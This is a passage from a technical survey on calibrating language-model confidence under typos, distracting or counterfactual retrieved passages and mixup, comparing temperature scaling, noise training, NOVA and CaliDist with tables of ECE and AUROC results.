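| 10% | 83.53% | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 30% | 51.60% | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| 50% | 31.15% | 0.301 | 0.292 |

Temperature scaling had almost no effect because the model was already well calibrated on clean messages, with a fitted temperature of only 1.03. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT needed a temperature of 1.52 on clean text, and scaling cut average ECE on noisy text from 0.133 to 0.079. A temperature fitted on clean data corrects the overconfidence found there, and any further improvement on noisy text happens by chance.

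Yu and colleagues got much better results on their edited French questions. They fitted one temperature per model on 840 unedited questions and, for comparison, separate temperatures on edited ones. The table shows four of their six models at the higher level of editing, with ECE in percent.

| Model | T fitted on original text | T fitted on edited text | ECE on edited text, unscaled | ECE on edited text, with T from original text |
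|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 5.61 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.57 | 1.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 24.19 | 5.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 16.63 | 3.10 |

The edits lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for every model, whereas even the lightest noise lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' classifier by nearly 10. Most of the miscalibration in the French test was therefore present before the edits, and a temperature could remove it. Qwen3-32B was underconfident, and correcting this required a temperature below 1. The single temperature increased NLL on some of the benchmark's seven tasks, but fitting one temperature per task reversed most of those increases.

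Yu and colleagues also tried correcting the text first, with the spelling checker LanguageTool. This raised accuracy on the more heavily edited questions by 0.2 to 0.9 points and changed accuracy on the original questions by less than 0.1. For every model, correcting the text and then applying the temperature gave lower NLL than either step alone. The test favoured the checker because the researchers accepted only the kinds of correction that would undo their own edits. A spelling checker is still an easy baseline to include for typos and, unlike temperature scaling, can recover some correct answers lost to them.

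*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) tested temperature scaling on image classifiers under 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. On a set of small photographs, temperature scaling cut the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049. But ECE remained at 0.180 or higher on a quarter of the corrupted test sets, and it grew with the intensity of the corruption. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered that upper quartile to 0.110. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though this still requires training and running the model five times.

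Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling worsened calibration when they replaced categories in advertising data with random ones. Median ECE was 0.097 without scaling and 0.113 with it. Their text experiment tested a small, older type of network on unfamiliar news topics, so it provides little evidence about typos.

*Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models* (Gasparin and Detommaso, 2024) compared temperature scaling on typos and on new domains, and found that it worked much better on new domains. For RoBERTa trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, it cut ECE from 11.6% to 4.5%. It helped far less on film reviews and news posts with heavy character noise.

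A single temperature can't distinguish clean inputs from perturbed ones when their logits are the same. If a readable review and a garbled one both produce the logits 3 and 1, they get the same confidence at any T, even if the model is right about readable reviews far more often. With two labels, temperature scaling also can't change the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same.

### Temperatures that respond to the input

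Zhang and colleagues proposed raising the temperature in step with the noise:

T_noisy = (1 + s) × T_clean

where s is the relative increase in average output entropy from clean to noisy text. If entropy rises from 0.4 to 0.6, s is 0.5 and a temperature of 1.2 becomes 1.8. Averaged over two models, three tasks and all the noise types and levels, ECE was 0.149 without scaling, 0.117 with the clean temperature and 0.046 with the adjusted one.

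The method needs no labels for the noisy text, but it compares each noisy message with its clean version, which a deployed system usually lacks. It also depends on noise making the model less certain overall. If noise turns confident right answers into equally confident wrong ones, entropy doesn't rise, so the temperature doesn't either.

Gasparin and Detommaso instead adjust each input separately. They measure the distance d between the model's internal representation of an input and its nearest neighbours in the training set, and then mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution:

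p_new = e^(−φd) × p_model + (1 − e^(−φd)) / K

A fitted number, φ, sets how fast confidence falls with distance. In one example, character noise flipped the predicted label of a positive film review, but the model's confidence stayed at essentially 1. The adjustment lowered it to 0.58 and left confidence on the clean review at 0.99. Across the noise tests, this method had lower ECE than temperature scaling, with the largest gains under heavier noise. It requires the training data and a sample of text from elsewhere, which needs no labels. For a developer who can't retrain the model, it is probably a better choice than temperature scaling because it can treat clean and noisy inputs in the same batch differently.

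### Running the baselines

Temperature scaling should come first because it takes almost no compute. A developer trains the model with the ordinary loss, fits the temperature T on clean examples not used for training or testing, and freezes it. The developer then measures accuracy, average confidence, ECE and NLL before and after scaling, on clean inputs and at each level of each perturbation family. If the scaled model is calibrated at every level, and accuracy falls at some of them, methods that take more compute may be unnecessary.

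The developer of a generative model has to fit the temperature to the confidence the application will use. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration of the next token from calibration of answers to questions, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. The fitting loss can also vary. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) considers both NLL and selective smoothing, which minimizes NLL on tokens the model predicted correctly and maximizes entropy on those it got wrong.

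Label smoothing is the second choice because it has the most evidence on language models, followed by focal loss and an entropy penalty. Reasonable starting values are 0.05 and 0.1 for β in label smoothing, 1 to 3 for γ in focal loss, and 0.1 and 0.3 for λ in the entropy penalty. Each setting needs several training runs because calibration varies with the random seed; Desai and Durrett averaged five. Each trained model also needs its own temperature, and results should be reported with and without it. Otherwise a new loss may appear to beat the ordinary one only because its overall level of confidence happens to be better. Choosing the setting by ECE on perturbed inputs alone is a mistake because it rewards lower confidence regardless of the effect on clean inputs.

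Fitting T on perturbed data can also leave the model miscalibrated. Suppose a two-label model always reports 90% confidence and is right on 90% of clean inputs but only 70% of misspelled ones. If T is fitted on misspelled inputs alone, it is about 2.6. Confidence drops to 70% on all inputs, which makes the model 20 points underconfident on clean ones. If T is fitted on an equal mixture, it is about 1.6 and confidence is 80% on all inputs, which is 10 points too low for clean inputs and 10 too high for misspelled ones. These errors cancel in the ECE over the mixture, which is zero, so the two groups need separate scores. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which studies paraphrased questions, similarly warns that a high temperature can make a model systematically underconfident.

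Fitting the temperature on perturbed data does little harm or good when accuracy barely changes, as in Yu and colleagues' tests. When accuracy falls sharply, no single temperature works. The best temperature for Desai and Durrett's BERT model was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Fitting on a mixture of clean and perturbed data makes sense only if the mixture matches the inputs users will send.

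## Training on noisy text: typos, irrelevant passages and contradictory passages

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples to the training set. To prepare a model for noisy inputs, a developer adds typos or distracting passages to some copies and trains on clean and noisy examples together. The model can then learn to recognize noisy inputs and treat them differently from clean ones, which a single temperature cannot do. How well calibrated the model becomes depends largely on the confidence label, the probability that training pushes it towards on each noisy example.

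### Choosing the confidence label

A developer can keep the clean example's label, soften it, or set a target based on whether the model answered the noisy input correctly.

Training on noisy text with clean labels can teach a classifier to lower its confidence by the right amount, even though a misspelled positive review still has a target of 1 for "positive". NLL is a proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label is correct among inputs that look alike. Suppose noise garbles the key word in some film reviews, leaving "a truly xqzv film", and 70% of the reviews that end up this way are positive. Each one has a target of 1 or 0 for "positive", but the loss over all of them is lowest when the predicted probability of "positive" is 0.70.

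A network trained on the same garbled review in every pass through the data can memorize the review's label and report a confidence of 0.99. Generating new typos for each pass makes memorization harder, although the rest of the review may still be enough to predict the label.

Softening a label moves part of the target probability to the other labels, as label smoothing does, but the amount grows with the noise. Suppose accuracy on the garbled reviews is 70%, so the developer sets the target for the correct label to 0.70. Among reviews the model labels positive, the target for "positive" is then 0.70 on the 70% that are positive and 0.30 on the rest, so the loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model ends up 12 points underconfident because softening counts the same uncertainty twice. Softening also lowers confidence on noisy reviews that are still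 readable. It is useful mainly when the model is memorizing its training examples, because it offsets some of the resulting overconfidence.

The remaining option is to run the model on the noisy input, check its answer, and train its confidence c towards y = 1 if the answer was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. If the loss is the Brier score, (c − y)², its average is lowest when c equals the share of right answers among similar inputs. This method suits verbal confidence, where the model writes a percentage after its answer, because the correct answer alone does not show what that percentage should be.

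| Label | Target on one garbled review | Confidence at the lowest loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 for the correct label | 0.70 | The model may memorize it |
| Softened | 0.70 for the correct label | 0.58 | Counts uncertainty twice |
| Set by the model's answer | 1 if it was right, 0 if wrong | 0.70 | Goes out of date |

Confidence targets based on the model's answers go out of date because training changes the answers. If a model got 50% of noisy questions right before training and 65% afterwards, confidence that matches the old targets is 15 points too low. The developer has to either collect new answers and train again, or correct the trained model's confidence.

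The precise form of the targets seems to matter less. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tested adding small random amounts to the confidence targets, using questions without perturbations. ECE was 0.04 with the random amounts and 0.05 without them, which was not a significant difference. But on trivia questions, GPT-4.1-mini reported 81 distinct confidence values with them and only 12 without. More distinct values make it easier to choose a confidence threshold that gives a desired accuracy.

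### Making typos

Most typo generators combine a few simple edits. Brom altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, deleting it, doubling it, or swapping it with the next one. A mixed setting combined these edits with lower-casing and removing punctuation and accents.

Other generators copy the errors of a particular source. *NAT* (2020) used a confusion table for scanned documents, which gives the probability that the scanning software reads one character as another. The software often reads "I" as "1", whereas a simple random generator makes every substitution equally likely. *NAT* also used lists of real human misspellings. *Adv-BERT* (2020) found that keyboard typos hurt BERT's performance when they fell in some words but barely mattered in others, and that the damage also depended on how the typo was made.

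*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on random character edits, especially deletions and insertions, made a translation model better at handling natural spelling mistakes. The benefit did not appear to extend to the non-standard language of social media, so a developer whose users write slang and abbreviations probably needs real examples of them.

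### Broken tokens and the noise rate

Typos are harmful partly because of how tokenizers split text. A tokenizer usually keeps a common word such as "novel" as one token, but it has no entry for "nvoel" and may split it into fragments such as "n", "vo" and "el", which the model has rarely seen together.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect with five families of tokenizers. At a noise rate of 10%, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a whole word. They also gave four encoders the same further training and tested them on judging sentence similarity. One encoder, CANINE, reads individual characters and so has no word tokens to break. With 10% of characters corrupted, it kept 70% of its clean score, while the three that used word fragments kept 49% to 55%. Broken tokens are only part of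 the explanation, because when the number of altered tokens was the same, changing words shifted a model's internal representation about three times as much as changing characters.

Noise rates are easy to misread because some studies report them per character and others per word. Tao and colleagues corrupted a share of all characters. When 10% of characters are corrupted, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵), so the noise is much heavier than in Brom's study, where 10% of words were corrupted.

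The error rate in real user messages is the best starting point for setting the noise level. Training should cover a range around that rate, including some heavy noise, because a model that sees only light typos gets no examples of how far its confidence should fall on heavily corrupted text. The training data should also include plenty of clean text. Brom added noise to half of the training items.

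Training on a mixture of noise types is safer than training on one type. When Tao and colleagues trained a sentence-similarity model on character noise, it became more robust only to character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected it just as well against character errors and kept its robustness to missing words. However, *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) found some transfer between noise types in models that interpret requests to a digital assistant.

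That 2021 study also compared adding misspellings during fine-tuning with adding them during extra pretraining. For picking out details such as dates and places in a request, noisy fine-tuning raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) by 6.1 points, while noisy pretraining raised it by only 0.3. Fine-tuning also took less compute.

### Calibration after typo training

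There is very little direct evidence on whether training on typos improves calibration. Most studies, including those surveyed in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), measure accuracy. The survey also covers training on misspellings chosen by an attacker.

Brom comes close to the needed experiment. Brom fine-tuned Laya, a 322-million-parameter model that picks one of the options listed in a request, to classify short messages to a digital assistant. Thresholds set on clean messages to reach 95% accuracy missed that target in at least 95% of trials under 11 of the 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise.

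Brom then repeated the fine-tuning with noise in half of the training items. On Portuguese messages with mixed noise in 10% of words, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss from noise. In English the gain was 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean messages did not fall in either language. But Brom reported only accuracy for the noise-trained model, so it is unknown whether its ECE improved or whether a threshold set on clean text would still have worked.

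Tao and colleagues measured how much a model's next-token probabilities changed when they corrupted its input. With 10% character noise, noise training reduced the average change, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, from 0.30 to 0.17. It also improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews, by 5% at the lightest noise and 19% at the heaviest, without affecting its accuracy on clean text. Steadier probabilities suggest that a model is less sensitive to noise, but they don't show whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

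Training on noisy text can raise a model's accuracy on such text while worsening its calibration. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on clean text. Typos lower its accuracy to 80% and its confidence to 84%, so it is 4 points overconfident. After noise training, typos lower its accuracy only to 85%, but its confidence stays at 90%, so it is 5 points overconfident.

*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of many kinds of training noise on accuracy and calibration. Its altered inputs were mostly images with crops, flips or similar changes, and the most effective noise for text was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It did not test misspellings. *Refining Corpora from a Model Calibration Perspective for Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024) considers calibration in models trained on artificial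 misspellings, but those models correct the misspellings rather than answering questions despite them.

The missing experiment needs a control model trained on clean text for the same number of passes through the data, because fine-tuning alone can change calibration a lot. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, and the ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next. Without a control, a developer could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the typos.

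Recalibration is another baseline that training on noisy text should beat. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used a histogram map, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured in that bin. The study tested several perturbations, including typos, but its main figures are for text in capital letters.

| Model and text | ECE without a map | ECE with a map fitted on clean text | ECE with a map fitted on capitals |
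|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, capitals | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Fine-tuned model, capitals | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

The map fitted on clean text achieved 63% of the possible improvement for the base model but only 38% for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model was already fairly well calibrated on clean text (ECE of 0.056, against 0.170 for the base model), so the map had less to correct. Noise training is worth doing only if it does better than these maps or allows one map to work for both clean and noisy text.

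### How added passages affect verbal confidence

The evidence is better for irrelevant and contradictory passages. Many language-model applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and the model reads them before answering. The search often returns unhelpful passages and sometimes returns wrong ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied how unhelpful passages affect verbal confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For four sets of questions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of unhelpful passage: irrelevant passages on another subject, related passages on the right subject that did not contain the answer, and counterfactual passages that supported a wrong answer. The models then read a correct passage either alone or with two unhelpful passages of the same kind.

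The table averages the results for two of the models over the four question sets and the three possible positions of the correct passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
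| With two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage. The models often adopted a wrong answer but stayed about as confident as with the correct passage alone, and AUROC fell to chance. Irrelevant and related passages increased ECE less, but they raised average confidence even though they added no evidence.

The four models were still better calibrated with retrieval than without it. Their average ECEs ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 with passages from a real Wikipedia search, and from 0.54 to 0.68 without any passages.

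### The NOVA rules and training data

Liu and colleagues set three rules for how a model should answer and state its confidence:

- If the passages contradict each other, give the answer and confidence that the model would have given without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, give the same answer and confidence as if they were absent.
- If no passage is useful, rely on what the model learned in training.

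The rule for irrelevant passages requires that they leave the model's confidence unchanged. The other two rules tie the model's confidence to what it would have been with no passages. That is a poor standard for these models, because their calibration was worst without passages. The training examples therefore need to follow the rules and also state a confidence that matches whether the answer was correct.

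Liu and colleagues built the data from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each input had three passages from one of three groups. In the conflicting group, the correct passage appeared with at least one counterfactual passage. In the consistent group, it appeared with related or irrelevant ones, and in the unhelpful group it was missing. The model judged each passage, judged the group as a whole, applied the rules, and then gave an answer and a confidence. It produced 16 sampled replies to each input, which a program filtered. These are the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B:

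| Filter | Replies left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The program could read the answer, confidence and judgments | 78,200 |
| The judgments of the passages were correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentioned the rules | 28,790 |
| The reply had the lowest Brier score for its question | 4,895 |
| All four models had a usable reply to the question | 2,801 |
| The three groups of passages were equally large | 1,945 |

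The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own 1,945 replies, so the method did not need a stronger model to write the answers. The check that replies followed the rules was weak because it only searched for keywords such as "rules" and "Step 4".

Choosing the reply with the lowest Brier score also bases the confidence target on the model's own answer, but it can teach overconfidence. Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of its 16 replies and always states 90% confidence. A right reply scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the filter keeps a right reply. Training on that reply teaches 90% confidence on a question the model got right only 25% of the time, which would be correct only if the model also learned to answer such questions reliably. Using the share of right replies, 25%, as the target would avoid this problem.

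### What NOVA training improved

The main test used the same kinds of artificial passage, on HotpotQA and three question sets that were not in the training data. The table gives ECE for each model and the averages over all four question sets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
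| Plain prompt, no training | 0.411 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.437 | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence alone | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.311 | 0.344 | 0.296 | 0.73 |

NOVA lowered average ECE by 10.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 27%. Roughly half of that came from putting the rules in the prompt, without training. Since the NOVA models also had the rules in their prompts, the fairest estimate of the effect of training is the fall in ECE from 0.350 to 0.296. Training also raised AUROC, which the rules alone had slightly lowered. Accuracy changed little for three models but fell by about 5 points for Llama.

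Training on the same answers and confidence labels without the reasoning did not help on average. It improved the Llama and Qwen models but made both DeepSeek models worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that training with the reasoning helps because models learn to reason about noisy passages. That is plausible, but removing the reasoning takes away both the rules about noise and the chance to think before answering. The DeepSeek models had been trained to write out long reasoning, so short replies may have disrupted them in particular. A control trained on ordinary reasoning without the rules would separate the two effects.

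Another experiment replaced the plain-prompt replies with NOVA replies for one type of input at a time. For Llama, ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336 when only inputs with at least two passages that suggested an answer received NOVA replies, to 0.377 when only inputs with one such passage did, and to 0.347 when only inputs with none did. Each replacement improved calibration, but no model was trained with one of the rules left out, so the experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed.

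The gains carried over to several new conditions. With five passages per question instead of three, average ECE on two question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.20. The rules alone achieved 0.23, so training added little. With real Wikipedia passages found by the search system Contriever, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the rules alone. This second result is more impressive because the training passages were all artificial.

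However, the tests did not include a new kind of noise, because the models had already trained on the related and irrelevant passages that are common in real search results. Liu and colleagues did not test misspelled passages or long documents, and they leave open how well the method would work in specialized fields such as medicine and law.

Calibration error also remains large after training. On the main test, the trained models had average ECEs of 0.26 to 0.34, above the 0.25 that Liu and colleagues cite as the limit for satisfactory calibration. NOVA makes stated confidence more useful for ranking answers, but an "80%" from one of these models cannot be taken as an 80% chance of being right.

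### When falling back on memory is wrong

The rule for contradictory passages makes sense when the model knows the subject well and the passages are unreliable, as with the false claim that Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*. In other cases, the rule discards the best evidence available.

One such case is a fact that has changed. An old article and a new one may name different chief executives for a company, and the model may remember only the earlier name. If it follows the rule, it will give an outdated answer, perhaps with high confidence, even though it could have used the articles' dates to tell which name is current.

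The rule also fails for facts the model never learned, including anything in a company's private files. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question asked for the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two others named different planets. The untrained model chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. The NOVA model detected the contradiction, ignored all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which appeared in none of them, with 10% confidence. The low confidence was appropriate, but the model had discarded the correct answer.

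The training data may encourage this behavior, since the models learned to disregard conflicting passages even though every conflicting group contained the correct one.

Calibration measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) may not show how much accuracy a model loses by relying on memory when passages conflict. Suppose a model's memory is right on 40% of a set of questions, while the official source among the passages is right on 80%. A model that answers from memory with 40% confidence has an ECE of zero, and so does one that follows the official source with 80% confidence, even though the second answers twice as many questions correctly. The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish them, at 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

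Liu and colleagues accept that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that a model's memory may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious choice for cases where the model can't tell which source is correct. In applications where it can tell, the model would do better to weigh the date and reliability of each source, choose the best-supported answer, and lower its confidence to match how often such choices are correct. Training it to do this would require examples whose sources differ in reliability.

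### Using distractors after training

Distracting text can also help correct the confidence of a model that has finished training. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading remarks to a prompt and checks whether the model changes its answer. The user still receives the original answer, but with lower confidence if the remarks led the model to change it.

The method works on questions with a fixed set of labels. It records the model's answer and confidence p on the original prompt, then runs the prompt again with a distractor for each label the model did not choose. Jawad and Caragea tested three styles of distractor. The first is a statement that a wrong answer is correct, for example one attributed to Wikipedia. The second is a question about whether the answer could be something else. The third is a misleading sentence inserted into the text the model has to judge.

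Let p′_j be the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives with distractor j, out of k distractors. CaliDist calculates

μ = (1/k) × the sum of p′_j over the distractors that changed the answer

δ = |p − average of p′_j|

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + a tiny constant)

The score λ is meant to be high when the answer and its confidence both stay steady. After rescaling λ to a range of 0 to 10, the method multiplies the original confidence by a number between 0 and 1:

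new confidence = p / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α)))

It finds α and β by searching for the lowest Brier score on 200 labelled validation examples.

Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7% across six models and seven datasets. The distractors also improved the ranking of answers. For Qwen3-8B on a set of common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.78. A question with three labels needs three runs of the model, while the methods they tested that measure agreement among sampled answers need 15.

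The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. For Llama-3.1-8B, average ECE was 7.4% with a fitted temperature and 4.1% to 4.5% with CaliDist. For Qwen3-8B, the fitted temperature lowered ECE only from 26.3% to 24.1%. A high enough temperature can reduce the confidence of almost any overconfident model, so the temperature search may have covered too narrow a range.

The formula for λ can also give a less stable answer a better score, because δ compares confidence levels without checking whether they refer to the same answer. Suppose a model's initial confidence is 0.90 and it is tested with two distractors. If its answer stays the same with one distractor, at 0.85 confidence, and changes with the other, at 0.70, then μ is 0.35, δ is 0.125 and λ is 5.2. If both distractors change the answer, each time at 0.88 confidence, μ rises to 0.88 but δ falls to 0.02, and λ rises to 6.0.

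CaliDist helped much less with the verbal confidence of commercial models. For GPT-4o-mini, average ECE was 11.9% before the correction and 10.9% to 12.2% after it, depending on the distractor. With token probabilities from the same model, average ECE fell from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1%. Verbal confidence may benefit less because models tend to state round numbers, so their stated confidence often does not change when a distractor is added, which leaves δ at zero.

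NOVA changes how a model answers when the passages it receives are noisy. CaliDist, by Jawad and Caragea, leaves the model unchanged. Jawad and Caragea measure calibration on the original prompts, and their results show that an answer's stability under distraction helps predict whether it is right. The results do not show that confidence stays calibrated when the user's own prompt already contains misleading text. Testing that would require adding one distractor to the prompt and then applying CaliDist with other distractors.

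## Mixup and regularization around the training data

Training on noisy copies of examples prepares a model only for the kinds of noise that a developer generates. Mixup, a more general approach, creates artificial examples by blending real ones and their labels, so the model trains on many examples whose correct output is uncertain. Related methods create artificial examples very close to the real ones. Researchers first used mixup on images, and the calibration results for text come from small models such as BERT. Those studies tested new domains or unseen classes, not typos or paraphrases.

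### How a blend works

Mixup takes two training examples and combines their inputs x and labels y in the same proportion λ:

x_new = λ × x_1 + (1 − λ) × x_2

y_new = λ × y_1 + (1 − λ) × y_2

Take a positive film review with the label (1, 0) and a negative one with the label (0, 1), and suppose that two numbers were enough to represent each review: (0.2, 0.8) for the first and (0.6, −0.4) for the second. With λ = 0.7, the blended input is (0.32, 0.44) and the blended label is (0.7, 0.3). The loss on the blend is

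−0.7 × log p_positive − 0.3 × log p_negative

and it is lowest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. If the model gives 0.95 instead, the gradient on the positive logit is 0.95 − 0.7 = +0.25, so training lowers that logit. Blending two positive reviews leaves the label at (1, 0).

During training, the software draws each new λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A larger α tends to make the blends more even. The larger of the two shares averages 0.94 when α is 0.1, 0.84 when α is 0.4, and 0.75 when α is 1.

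Soft labels limit confidence because the model can no longer reduce its loss by making every prediction more extreme. On the 0.7/0.3 blend, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts a probability of 0.7, and it rises if the model predicts a higher one. To fit blends in all proportions, the model's confidence has to change gradually between a positive review and a negative one. This might also help under perturbation, since a small change to the input would be less likely to produce a confident mistake.

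The blended labels matter more for calibration than the blended inputs. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) blended images but gave each blend the full label of the image with the larger share, and did not get the calibration benefit of ordinary mixup. They also trained image networks for 1,000 passes through the data. The training loss fell to about zero without mixup, but with mixup it stayed well above zero and ECE did not drift upwards.

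### Where to blend text

Averaging two images gives a double exposure, but there is no such average for text. A tokenizer gives each token an arbitrary number, and the number halfway between those for "film" and "dull" belongs to some unrelated token. Researchers therefore blend the vectors that the model computes from the text, in one of three places:

- Input mixup blends the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, position by position.
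- Manifold mixup blends the hidden states, the vectors that a later layer produces.
- Sentence-level mixup blends the single vector that represents the whole passage just before the final layer.

Papers use the term "manifold mixup" differently. Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, use it for blending at a layer chosen at random for each batch, while other studies use it for blending only at the last layer. Zhang and Vaidya also reverse the effect of α, saying that low values give more even blends.

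Blending position by position causes two problems. The texts usually differ in length, so the shorter one needs padding tokens. In a test with 64 training examples, accuracy was 82% when Zhang and Vaidya padded each pair only to the length of its longer text, and 69% when they padded every text to the maximum length. The blend may also combine a noun in one sentence with a verb in the other. That probably does little harm when a few strong words decide the label, as in film reviews, but it can badly hurt performance on a task that depends on grammar.

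### Conflicting results

The early results were good. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup improved the calibration of a small convolutional network on all three of their text datasets, two of film reviews and one of question types. Zhang and Vaidya then fine-tuned BERT on five tasks. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Dataset and training examples | No mixup | Input | Manifold | Sentence-level |
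|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, 25,000 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| IMDb film reviews, 32 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 21.0 |
| AG News topics, 120,000 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| AG News topics, 32 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?), 8,551 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?), 2,491 | 27.6 | – | – | 20.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 9,427 | 24.8 | – | – | 21.8 |

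The paper's abstract claims reductions of up to 50%. The largest reduction was 43% with the full training sets, on IMDb, and 88% with only 32 training examples. The paper does not compare mixup with temperature scaling.

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, found the opposite. They used the same tasks and settings as Desai and Durrett. The third task, recognizing paraphrases, uses QQP (questions from Quora) for training and TwitterPPDB (sentences from Twitter) as the new domain. The table shows BERT's ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, with their modified mixup in the last row.

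| Training | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI (new domain) | TwitterPPDB (new domain) | HellaSWAG (new domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 → 1.14 | 2.71 → 0.97 | 2.49 → 0.85 | 7.09 → 3.61 | 8.51 → 7.15 | 12.62 → 12.83 |
| Input mixup | 7.73 → 3.18 | 9.04 → 3.36 | 7.08 → 2.08 | 19.51 → 3.56 | 11.70 → 5.03 | 10.93 → 4.24 |
| Last-layer mixup | 3.17 → 1.77 | 8.55 → 6.11 | 5.18 → 1.09 | 12.92 → 2.34 | 12.10 → 7.98 | 9.82 → 5.12 |
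| Guided mixup | 1.29 → 0.77 | 2.05 → 1.02 | 2.01 → 0.81 | 2.73 → 3.50 | 5.69 → 3.16 | 5.49 → 4.11 |

Input mixup tripled ECE on SNLI and nearly tripled it on MNLI. Temperature scaling removed most of this increase, which suggests that mixup had mainly shifted the overall level of confidence. After scaling, input mixup was still worse than ordinary training on all three training domains. Outside those domains, it was about equal on MNLI and clearly better on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG.

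### Does mixup help only overconfident models?

The results may conflict because mixup lowers confidence, which would help an overconfident model but make a well-calibrated one underconfident. The calibration of the models trained without mixup is consistent with this explanation. Zhang and Vaidya trained BERT for 5 to 10 passes through the data, and its ECE without mixup was at least 5.0%. Park and Caragea trained for at most 3 passes, and their ordinary models had an ECE below 3% on the training domains.

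The best test is on images. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied mixup to four datasets on which ordinary networks varied widely in how miscalibrated they were. These are the ECEs for one network, ResNet-50, again before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.67 → 0.87 | 1.89 → 1.03 | 13.7 → 1.18 |
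| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 3.99 → 0.79 | 2.22 → 1.07 | 11.5 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 12.5 → 2.41 | 6.63 → 1.87 | 7.44 → 2.66 |
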